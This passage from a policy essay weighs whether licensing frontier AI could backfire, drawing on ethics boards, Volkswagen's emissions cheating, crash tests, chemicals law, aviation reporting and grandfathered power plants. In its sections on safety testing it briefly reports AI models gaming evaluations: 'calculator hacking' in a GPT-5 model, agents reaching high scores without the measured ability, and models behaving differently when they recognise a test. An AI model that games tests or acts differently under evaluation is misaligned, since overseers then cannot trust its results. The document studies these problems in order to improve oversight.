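The damage also depends on whether the company hires more people. In an invented example, a careful company has ten people working on the dangers they consider worst, and a licence creates enough work for four people. If the company hires nobody, only six remain on the worst dangers, but if it hires four more, it loses only money. A careless company with a single safety researcher would have to hire several, and its models would probably get safer. Diverting effort therefore does the most harm at companies that already take safety seriously, especially if experienced people are too scarce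 to hire.

### Evidence from research ethics boards

1a3orn gives no data for the story but points to institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that must approve most American research on people before it starts. The comparison is useful because researchers have measured how much of their time these boards take.

Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) kept a record while they sought approval for one observational study at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study to qualify for a quick review. Ten sites gave it one, 31 insisted on a full review, one exempted it and one rejected it as too risky. The staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals over 19 months, and the median site took 286 days. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form, while only 12% required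 any change to procedure or substance. Twelve sites asked for provisions that directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

Barnett, Campbell and colleagues (2016) estimated in *The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research* that approvals took 38% of the budget of their study of hand hygiene in 50 Australian hospitals. Three-quarters of the time spent on approvals went on repeat applications. One committee wanted more than 7,000 printed pages, although it knew another committee had already approved the study. A later trial in 11 hospitals spent only 2% of its budget on approvals. *Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* reported that extra reviews in an American study of addiction treatment at eight sites cost the equivalent of 16.8% of the grant and had "no discernible impact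 on human subjects protection".

Boards also seem to concentrate on what is easy to check. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015) counted 65 changes that 35 boards in Germany and Austria requested to the consent documents of two studies. Twenty-three were about grammar and readability, and two were about the risk of the intervention. Kästner and colleagues still see the wording changes as protection, since people need to understand what they are agreeing to. In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) searched the guidance that 35 American institutions give to their boards and applicants. Almost all of it covered study design, but only about half covered ways to reduce bias, and 10% covered confounders, outside factors that can produce a misleading result. The need for approval can also discourage improvements. One researcher in a British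 survey, *Is bureaucracy being busted in research ethics and governance*, complained that changing a sentence on a leaflet required a new amendment, so people did not bother even when the change would improve the study.

Some reviews are more substantive. Ethics committees at 15 sites raised 82 concerns about an HIV prevention study involving young people, and *An HIV Prevention Protocol Reviewed at 15 National Sites* classed only about 12% of them as editorial.

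All these figures measure the boards' burdens much better than their benefits. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, found 198 empirical studies of ethics review, none of which was a controlled trial. The US Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reported that the federal agencies in charge had not assessed how effectively the boards protect people. The agencies have since gathered experts to discuss possible measures but have not introduced any. Boards may also prevent harm by deterring researchers from proposing dangerous studies, an effect that can't be measured by counting requested changes.

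The boards are good evidence that requiring approval can waste a lot of skilled people's time, but weak evidence that it makes anyone less safe, because only the provisions that increased participants' risk count as a backfire. Much of the waste came from asking many committees the same questions about low-risk work, and one national authority dealing with a handful of frontier developers would mostly avoid this. The boards' habit of checking documents could carry over more easily, because an AI regulator would also find it easier to spot a badly worded form than a model's ability that nobody has explored.

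### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen is the best-known example of a company gaming a test under an approval rule. Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from California's air quality regulator, CARB. Volkswagen sold diesel cars under this system with software that detected emissions tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes how the software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and made them less effective in normal driving. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 482,000 of them were on sale in the United States from 2008 onwards, and the authorities discovered the software only after an independent analysis, according to *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles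 to Check Emissions*, from the trade association NACS.

The EPA accused Volkswagen on 18 September 2015. A week later it told all car makers that it was adding tests to look for such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). ScienceBlog's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Additional Clean Air Act Violations* (2015) reported that on 2 November the EPA accused the group of using a similar device in cars with larger, 3.0-litre engines, which emitted up to nine times the permitted amount.

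An approved product can therefore fail badly at what the authority tested. But the case doesn't show that approval increased pollution. Without emission standards, Volkswagen would have had little reason to fit the controls, and its competitors' cars would probably have been dirtier too. The rule would have increased pollution overall only if trust in the certificate had led so many people to buy these diesels instead of cleaner cars that the added pollution outweighed what the rule prevented elsewhere.

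### Crash tests on one side of the car

Car makers can also design for a test without cheating. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, introduced a crash test in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour with only a quarter of its width, on the driver's side. Thirteen manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating of "good".

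IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had all earned a good rating. Only one did well enough on that side to earn a good rating there. The last column of the table compares how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the cabin.

| SUV | Passenger-side result | Did both sides look alike? | Intrusion compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|---|
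| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Yes | Similar |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Yes | Almost identical |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Yes | Slightly more |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Yes | Substantially more |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Yes | Substantially more |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | No | 10 inches more |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | No | 13 inches more |

The Mazda and the Subaru looked the same on both sides even after the engineers removed the bumper covers. A manufacturer can strengthen one side with a different material or a few extra millimetres of metal, so an inspector who only looked at the car would miss the difference.

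The engineers also ran an older test, in which the barrier hits 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of the Honda and the Toyota, and both did well. Countries where people drive on the left run that older test on the right side of the car, where the driver sits, so a company that sells the same model worldwide has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the newer test, and only on the left. IIHS had even encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side, since every car on the road has a driver but many have no passenger.

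IIHS then added a passenger-side test and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars tested earned a good rating, according to Auto Connected Car News' *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles*. By 2023, virtually every vehicle IIHS tested did well on both sides, according to its *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*.

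The ratings also predict deaths on the road. IIHS compared drivers in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020 and found that those in cars with a good rating were 12% less likely to die than those in cars with a poor one. The risk was 11% lower with an acceptable rating and 5% lower with a marginal one, though the 5% difference could be chance, according to *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*. The analysis adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. IIHS had to count all frontal crashes because the records do not identify the kind that the test imitates, so the benefit in those crashes is probably larger. However, cars with good ratings may also have had other modern safety features, which could explain part of the difference.

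Manufacturers designed cars to do well on this test, and drivers ended up safer. The results suggest that passengers gained less, but not that they were worse off than before 2012. A narrow test backfires if work on the tested part detracts from the rest. This is a bigger worry with AI because the few researchers working on the test might otherwise be studying a more serious danger, and because training a model to do better in one respect can make it worse in another.

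### What AI safety tests measure well and badly

Tests before release can find dangers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos model to the public for the time being, because internal tests had shown that it could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, takes this as evidence that companies will act without a government mandate. He also argues that the government can't certify a model as safe when even its developer can't predict all its failures. But an authority could still act when tests find a dangerous ability, as the Mythos tests did, though proving that a model has no dangerous abilities is much harder.

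Tests of how models respond to harmful requests are more reliable for some harms than for others. A typical benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, usually another AI model with instructions for judging the answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested 13 open-weight models on every combination of prompt set and scorer from five popular benchmarks. The benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order for concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. If benchmarks measure separate harms, two benchmarks' results for fraud should be more alike than one benchmark's results for fraud and for privacy. Only four of the ten categories of harm met this standard.

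The results depended heavily on the scorer. One benchmark's own scorer rated about 97% of the answers to its prompts unsafe, while a scorer from another benchmark rated only about 12% of the same answers unsafe. The first counted almost any answer as unsafe, while the second checked for specific harmful details. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks whatever the combination of prompts and scorer, but the rank of one model, which its developers had adapted for finance, varied by nine places. An authority could use such tests to reject the worst models with some confidence. For a model in the middle, approval could depend on which scorer the authority used, and if the law let developers choose their own tester, they would have good reason to pick a lenient one.

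People who build these benchmarks know about some of the problems. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports on five interviews in which developers of safety benchmarks described how hard it is to get people to agree on what counts as unsafe. The interviews also showed a gap between what the benchmarks are for and how useful they are for checking real products.

Part of that gap exists because companies sell more than a bare model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that access to web search changes a model's answers. It warns that CAISI's draft testing guidelines will miss important features of finished products if testers mainly check accuracy and only use an API, the connection through which other software calls the model. When testing agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, testers may also misread a success if they look only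 at the outcome. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that testers need to read the record of what the agent did, because an agent can reach a high score in ways that don't reflect the ability the test should measure.

### Does a result before release predict behaviour in use?

According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a test can support conclusions about real use only if there are enough trials, the inputs resemble real use, and there is some reason to think the model has not merely learned to pass the test.

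Even running enough trials is difficult. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n is about 3/p. So 300 clean trials are enough to show with the usual 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in 100,000, the authority would need about 300,000 clean trials, and the result would still apply only to the kinds of requests included in the test.

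OpenAI has measured how well its own tests predict a model's behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to count the misbehaviour. They compared this simulation with one of the company's usual tests, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For the kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the usual test predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the simulation predicted it 92% of the time.

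The simulation was less accurate at predicting exact rates. Its estimates were generally within two to five times the true figure. For GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It was furthest off on "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that had appeared in GPT-5.1. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real number was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

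These results are a serious problem for an authority that relies only on the usual kind of test, though they come from one company and one product. The simulation would help most with common problems. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about three cases per 100,000, but supporters of licensing mostly fear disasters that might begin with a single conversation. To find such rare dangers, an authority would still need testers who try to make the model do harm, as Williams and colleagues also recommend.

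The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this problem an evaluation gap and notes that some error-prone models have scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

### Making the tests harder to game

An authority could keep changing its tests and not announce them in advance. Car makers improved the passenger's side once IIHS tested it, and AI developers would presumably respond to new tests too. But IIHS took five years to add the passenger side, and a frontier model can be out of date long before that. Lawmakers could set the goal in the law and let the authority update the tests, which might have made Alice's work on faces unnecessary. The authority could also tell developers what standard a model must meet but keep the questions secret, since a fixed question bank like China's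 is easier to prepare for. But secrecy would make it much harder for outsiders to notice a bad test. Khan and Hadfield-Menell could compare the five benchmarks only because the benchmarks were public.

Another remedy is to compare test results with what happens in real use. This comes too late for a dangerous open-weight model, but it can improve the decision about the developer's next model. Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish their predictions before a release and then report how accurate they were. An authority could also set tougher tests for any developer whose predictions had repeatedly been too optimistic. The authority would not have to depend entirely on the developer's data. When Williams and colleagues ran their simulation on public collections of chats, the predictions were weaker but still informative.

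Supporters of licensing can also point out that companies game voluntary tests. No law required a good result in the IIHS crash test, yet manufacturers strengthened the side of the car that IIHS tested. AI developers already quote benchmark scores in their reports on new models, so they have a reason to tune models to those benchmarks even without licensing. Critics therefore need to show that licensing would make the problem worse. It might, because failing the test could block a model's release, and because every developer would be preparing for the same official test.

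But a public authority, unlike a voluntary tester, can demand access to the full model and the records of earlier tests, and it can punish cheating. The Clean Air Act prohibited software like the kind Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests, although the company sold its cars for seven model years before the authorities accused it.

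## Would developers stop looking for dangers or hide what they find?

Critics of licensing worry that developers would avoid running some tests altogether, as well as gaming the ones they run. If evidence of a danger can delay or block a release, a developer benefits from not producing that evidence, and it can do this without lying or breaking a rule. For example, a team might drop a proposed experiment after a manager asks what would happen if the result were bad.

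### What a test costs when bad news delays the release

Suppose a developer can test its new model for a dangerous ability. The test costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of finding the danger. If the danger is discovered only after release, the developer expects to lose $200 million in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. Finding it early would let the developer fix it cheaply and avoid that loss, so the test is worth 10% of $200 million, or $20 million. Since that is more than the test costs, the developer would run it if no licence were required.

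Now suppose that the developer needs a licence, and that finding a danger causes a delay costing $500 million. The expected cost of testing rises to $55 million, which is $5 million for the test plus a 10% chance of the delay. The developer no longer runs the test, because it would do so only if it expected an undiscovered danger to cost more than $550 million, compared with $50 million before.

The answer changes again if the law requires this particular test. The developer can't release the model without a result, so it can't save the $55 million by skipping the test. Checks by the authority can have a similar effect. If the authority were certain to find the danger itself, and finding it that late cost the developer $700 million instead of $500 million, testing first would cost $5 million and save $20 million on average.

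But the incentive remains for any danger that the required tests don't cover. If one of the developer's researchers suspects a problem that the rules don't mention and the authority is unlikely to find, the developer again weighs $55 million against $20 million. Lists of required tests always have gaps. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test how well a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. The gaps would be much larger for frontier AI, because nobody can yet list the harms.

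### The economics of choosing not to know

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) studied the same choice for ordinary products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, the source of the bicycle and mattress examples. In their model, each firm makes a different product and doesn't know how harmful it is, but can pay to find out. Mandatory disclosure requires the firm to tell customers whatever it learns, while voluntary disclosure lets it keep quiet. Customers are suspicious of a silent firm, but they can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never tested. A firm therefore loses less by staying silent than by admitting to a serious danger, so it has more reason to test when it can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one.

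An example with invented numbers, using the paper's formulas, shows how a duty to disclose can backfire. Each product does either $2 or $6 of harm per unit, with equal probability, and costs nothing to make. The number of units a firm sells is 10 minus the price minus the harm customers expect. If customers expect harm of h, the firm's maximum profit is (10 − h)²/4. That comes to $16 for a product known to be safer, $4 for one known to be more dangerous, and $9 if customers know only that the average harm is $4. Testing a product costs $3 for two-thirds of the firms and $6 for the rest.

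If firms must disclose what they learn, a firm that tests earns either $16 or $4. The average is $10, only $1 more than it earns without testing. That doesn't cover the cost of a test, so no firm tests. If firms may keep silent, those with the cheaper test use it. Half of the silent firms are then hiding a bad result and half never tested, so customers expect $5 of harm from any silent firm, and each silent firm earns $6.25. Testing gives a firm an even chance of earning $16 instead, an average gain of about $4.88, which is more than the cheaper test costs.

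| Rule | Firms that test | Average harm per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Firms may keep silent | Two-thirds | $11 |
| Firms must disclose what they know | None | $12 |
| Firms must test and disclose | All | $10 |

Firms sell three units on average in every row, so the differences in harm come entirely from which products people buy. Forcing firms to disclose raises the harm from $11 to $12, because customers lose information they would have used. Forcing them to test as well lowers it to $10. Whether mandatory disclosure alone raises the harm depends on the price of a test. If the cheaper test cost 50 cents, two-thirds of the firms would use it under either rule, and mandatory disclosure would reduce the harm to about $10.70.

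Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society once they also count the cost of testing and what people gain from the products. They say disclosure would clearly be desirable if the government could perfectly control what firms investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so.

In the model, firms can hide bad findings because customers can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding something or never looked. A licensing authority doesn't have to guess, because it can refuse any application that lacks the required evidence. The model also leaves out the main reason to want safety tests for AI, which is that developers can fix what they find. That makes it more valuable for developers to look, and more harmful if they stop.

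Liability also affects whether developers look for dangers and disclose them. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, argued that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to investigate. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes even if it took proper care, so it wants to know how much it might have to pay. In Polinsky and Shavell's later model, a strictly liable firm may even want to publicise a danger it finds, if the warning would lead customers to use the product more carefully. Both arguments assume that victims can win their cases.

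### Forty years of American chemicals law

Wagner, a law professor, argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that victims of toxic products often can't get the evidence they need to prove their case. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to show a court scientific evidence that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, but the research would mainly help people who want to sue. If the manufacturer does none, probably nobody will. Wagner concluded that "it is only rational for manufacturers to choose ignorance", and criticised Shavell for assuming that victims could get the evidence elsewhere.

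This incentive comes from the courts and would exist without any regulator, so AI developers may already have some of it. How much they have depends on the harm. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, the company notices at once and has records of what happened. It would be much harder to prove that a chatbot had helped someone start an epidemic.

American chemicals law made the problem worse. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA at least 90 days before they made a new chemical. They had to hand over any test results they already had, but they didn't have to run tests. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* explains that a company could start selling the chemical after the 90 days if the agency didn't object, although the agency could demand data as a condition of approval.

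Most companies sent no test data. Only about 15% of the notices contained results on health or safety, the EPA estimated in GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005). The share had changed little since 1983, when a congressional study found information on long-term safety in about 17%. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and could take more than a year. The EPA had to predict how toxic a new chemical was from existing tests of similar molecules. Its officials believed that these predictions erred on the side of caution. But when a chemical company checked some of them against real tests in 2001, the predictions of effects on algae growth were wrong about a quarter of the time.

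The EPA could order tests only if it already had enough evidence to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies would make a great deal of it and expose people or the environment to it. It also had to show that the existing data were inadequate. By 2005, it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when its reviews began in 1979.

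Wagner writes that a company that volunteered worrying research was likely to face a demand for more tests or a long argument about restrictions, while a company that reported no known dangers would probably escape attention. Wagner (2004) made the same complaint about environmental law more generally, arguing that existing laws fail to make companies assess the harm they might cause and then penalize those that do so by regulating them more.

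Companies did not always skip tests deliberately. Wagner cites a study of nine companies in which so many people shared the work of designing a product that managers could wrongly assume somebody had tested its safety. Employees also wanted to get products to market, and many managers could expect to have changed jobs before any harm appeared. Companies can neglect safety tests for these reasons whether or not they need a licence, so testing would not be thorough even without licensing.

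Products that needed tests and approval had a better record. Wagner reproduces estimates from the National Research Council's *Toxicity Testing* (1984) of how much scientists knew about different groups of chemicals:

| Group | Tests and approval before sale? | No toxicity information | Enough for a complete assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their ingredients | Usually | 25% | 18% |
| Pesticides and their ingredients | Usually | 38% | 10% |
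| Food additives | Often | 46% | 5% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | No | 56% | 2% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | No | 78% | 0% |
| Other chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | No | 76% | 0% |

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the law, because people swallow drugs on purpose, and drug companies would probably test their products more than paint companies do even if no law required it. Drug testing was also incomplete, with no toxicity information for a quarter of drugs. But companies tested the chemicals they made in huge quantities no more often than the rest, which suggests that the number of people at risk did little by itself to make companies test.

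In 2016, Congress required the EPA to find that a new chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" before a company can make it, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2016). Congress also made it easier for the EPA to require tests. Previously, the agency had to make a case against a chemical before it could ask for more data, according to *2016 Amendments to TSCA*, a summary by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association. In most cases, the agency must now start with simple screening tests and use the results to decide whether a company must do more. The reform didn't create a standard set of tests for every new chemical, but a company with too little evidence could no longer wait for the 90 days to run out. In August 2026, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate not to weaken the law in a planned overhaul,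 according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

Critics of AI licensing can fairly cite the old chemicals law as proof that a review can reward ignorance. But until 2016 the law worked like a blocking power. It required no tests, and companies could go ahead unless the government stopped them. Under a licence, companies need approval first, and most proposals would also require tests. The precedent should therefore worry supporters of the FRONTIER Act, which relies on a blocking power, more than supporters of the MONITOR Act, the only one of the three bills with a full licence. The SAFE AI Act also relies on a blocking power, but it would put government evaluators inside the companies, so a developer could not keep the government ignorant just by doing nothing.

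A licence with required tests doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to test for. Liability rules could help to uncover these alongside a licence. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) argues that such rules should make companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning, as well as disclose what they know. For AI, a court might ask whether a competent developer would have run the missing test. In the invented example, a rule like this would raise the developer's expected loss from an undiscovered danger above $200 million, but that loss would have to exceed $550 million to make up for the delay.

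### How aviation gets people to report their mistakes

Aviation regulators have taken the opposite approach and made it less risky to report safety problems. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

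The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. It soon decided that people would be more open with an organisation that couldn't punish them, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began collecting the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send them. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. If the FAA later finds that someone who sent a report broke a rule, it records the violation but waives the fine or suspension, as long as the person reported within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover intentional violations, crimes or accidents.

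NASA has received more than two million reports, so people will describe their own mistakes on these terms. We can't tell from the reports how many crashes the system has prevented, since nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported. But they do show that an industry can be both licensed and open. The FAA licenses pilots and must approve each aircraft design, and people in aviation still report problems because the immunity keeps a report from leading to punishment.

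An AI authority could copy only part of this. A pilot who reports a mistake after a flight has only punishment to fear, and the FAA can waive it. A developer that reports a danger before release mostly fears the delay, which the authority can't waive without letting a dangerous model out. But the authority could promise not to fine developers for what they report, and it could review repaired models first. If that cut the cost of the delay in the invented example from $500 million to $100 million, the expected cost of testing would fall to $15 million. That is less than the $20 million the test is worth, so the developer would go back to running it.

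Immunity would also need limits. A developer shouldn't be able to escape punishment by reporting a danger it had known about for a year, just as a pilot can't use the system to excuse a deliberate violation.

### What AI developers disclose

Leading AI developers already publish a good deal of bad news about their models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it added stricter safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause serious harm. In April 2026, Anthropic went further and held back its Mythos model after testing it.

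These disclosures count against the simplest form of the critics' argument, because the companies looked for dangers and published what they found even though doing so had downsides for them. But each company decided for itself what consequences the finding would have, and in the two cases from 2025 it released the model anyway, whereas a licence would let someone else decide. Companies have also been inconsistent about voluntary disclosure. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without one, saying it was not a frontier model.

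The consequences became much more serious in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger thezvi complained that many people were blaming the company for repeatedly pointing out what its models could do. By thezvi's account, the policy writer Dean Ball also called this blame backwards and said that the White House would refuse releases by default until it had worked out its rules. Other developers might conclude that it is safer to say less. However, the administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, so the restrictions weren't limited to Anthropic.

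Evidence from a few weeks of improvised policy can show that developers had a motive to keep quiet about dangers, but not that they acted on it. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing which dangers each developer tested for, and how much detail it published, before and after June 2026. They would have to account for models becoming more capable, since a stronger model gives its developer more to report. They would also struggle to detect a developer that kept publishing the usual results but dropped its more exploratory tests, because outsiders rarely know which tests a company considered.

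California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, resembles the duty to disclose in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and they may not make misleading statements about those risks. They must also publish and follow a plan for assessing these risks, which makes it harder to stop looking for dangers altogether. But developers write the plans themselves, and the duty to disclose gives them a reason to leave out tests that might turn out badly.

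### Whistleblowers

Employees often know what a developer has found, and some of them will report it if they safely can. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

California's law now forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may not be protected.

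Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect workers across the country who report serious dangers to the public or illegal conduct. Many laws protect only people who report a crime or a broken rule, and releasing a dangerous model may be legal. If a licence required developers to give the authority every sign of danger they found, hiding one would be illegal, and an employee who reported it would be better protected.

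Whistleblowers can expose a suppressed result much more easily than a failure to test. An employee can copy a suppressed report, but if nobody ran the test, there is nothing to copy. At most, the employee can say that someone proposed a test and a manager refused, and the manager will usually have a respectable reason, such as the cost. Strong whistleblower protection could even discourage testing, because a developer that expects its findings to leak is in much the same position as a firm that must disclose everything, and in Polinsky and Shavell's model such firms test least. An authority could reduce this problem by asking developers to list the safety tests they considered and rejected, with reasons. A cancelled test would then leave a record, and an employee could report that the list was incomplete.

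## Would older models stay in use because safer ones need new approval?

Approval rules usually cover only products released after the rule takes effect. This exemption for existing products, called grandfathering, means that companies pay for approval only on new products. Critics expect people to keep using old products longer as a result, even when the new ones are safer. They also expect companies to present new products as small changes to old ones to avoid a full review.

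Peter Huber, an American engineer and lawyer, developed this argument in a 1983 law review article, "The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation". Huber (1983) gave a shorter version for general readers in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*. He observed that Congress usually deals with familiar risks, such as cars and coal, by setting standards, and an agency has to show that a product is dangerous before restricting it. For new risks, such as nuclear plants and food additives, Congress usually requires permission in advance, and the applicant has to show that the product is safe. Unclear evidence therefore keeps new products off the market but leaves old ones in use.

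The applicant also pays for the evidence. If testing a new pesticide costs $20 million and its maker expects to earn only $19 million from it, the maker won't apply, however safe the pesticide is. Huber thought politicians accepted this because people complain when they lose a product they already use, but don't notice when one never goes on sale.

In most of Huber's examples, the law stopped the agency from comparing a new product with the one it would replace. The FDA could not approve the sweetener aspartame just because it was safer than saccharin, which Congress had kept legal by a special act. The FDA also banned a type of plastic bottle because small amounts of a carcinogen leached into the drink, although exploding glass bottles had been injuring tens of thousands of Americans a year. Huber doesn't estimate how many cancers the ban prevented, so we can't tell whether it did more harm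 than good.

His argument depends on new products being safer than the ones they replace, which he thought was almost always true. That assumption is only partly true of AI. A new model may make fewer mistakes than the last one but also be better at breaking into computers. Keeping people on the old model would then cause more ordinary errors but make a catastrophe less likely. Most licensing proposals aim mainly to prevent catastrophes, and the older model is often safer in that respect.

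### Why a rule for new machines keeps old ones running

Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explains the economics with a simple model. A firm buys a machine if it expects the machine's earnings, after upkeep, to cover the price. Upkeep rises as the machine ages, and the firm scraps the machine when its yearly upkeep exceeds its yearly earnings.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine costs $100 million and its annual upkeep starts at zero and rises by $2 million every year. Ignoring interest, the firm breaks even if the machine earns $20 million a year and runs for 10 years. Now a rule adds $44 million to the price of new machines only. Nobody will buy one until the price of its output rises enough for it to earn $24 million a year. But the old machines then earn $24 million too, so their owners run them for 12 years instead of 10.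 If the old machines are much dirtier than the new ones, the two extra years of pollution can outweigh the rule's benefit for a while.

Something like this may have happened with American cars after 1981, when stricter limits on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides took effect for new cars. The economist Howard Gruenspecht estimated the limits' effects from how drivers respond to car prices and how much the limits added to the cost of a car. By Stavins's account, he found that the limits cut sales of new cars by 2% to 5% over five years. Because people kept their old cars, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the limits, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxides fell from the start. After six years, emissions of all three were lower, and by 1990 the limits had reduced carbon monoxide by 4.5% and hydrocarbons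 by 15%.

This was a true backfire, because two kinds of pollution got worse than they would have been without the rule. The effect was small and temporary. The finding comes from a calculation about drivers' behaviour, since nobody could measure what the same cars would have emitted without the limits. Gruenspecht also calculated that paying owners $250 to scrap a 15-year-old car would have cut pollution more than the limits did.

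### Coal plants built before the rule

Power plants last much longer than cars, so grandfathering them can do harm for longer. In 1977, Congress created New Source Review, a permit system that in practice made new coal boilers install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke. Installing one on a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million. Existing boilers were exempt. Lawmakers expected these to close after about 30 years, but more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. In 2004, 56% of large American coal boilers still had no controls for either sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, according to the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006).

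Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, estimated how much of this was due to the exemption. They compared exempt boilers with boilers that needed permits, and adjusted for age, size, fuel, local demand and other sulphur rules. The permit system covered boilers of different sizes and uses from different dates, which helped them to separate its effect from the effect of age. They found that exempt boilers:

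- ran for about 787 more hours a year;
- were 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive another year, which cut their chance of closing by 84% compared with the average;
- emitted about 2 pounds more sulphur dioxide per hour for each megawatt of capacity.

Bialek and colleagues calculated that the exempt boilers they studied emitted 5.2 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1998, and would have emitted 1.6 million tons less without the exemption. They put the damage from the extra pollution at $65 billion for that year.

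These large numbers don't show whether the rule increased pollution, which is the question critics of licensing raise. Bialek and colleagues compared the exemption with a world in which every boiler had to meet the strict rule. Showing that the rule backfired would require a comparison with a world without it, where the new boilers would mostly have had no scrubbers either. Much of the $65 billion comes from old boilers that would have been just as dirty without the rule. The rule backfired only if the extra years and hours it kept old boilers running added more sulphur than scrubbers removed at new plants.

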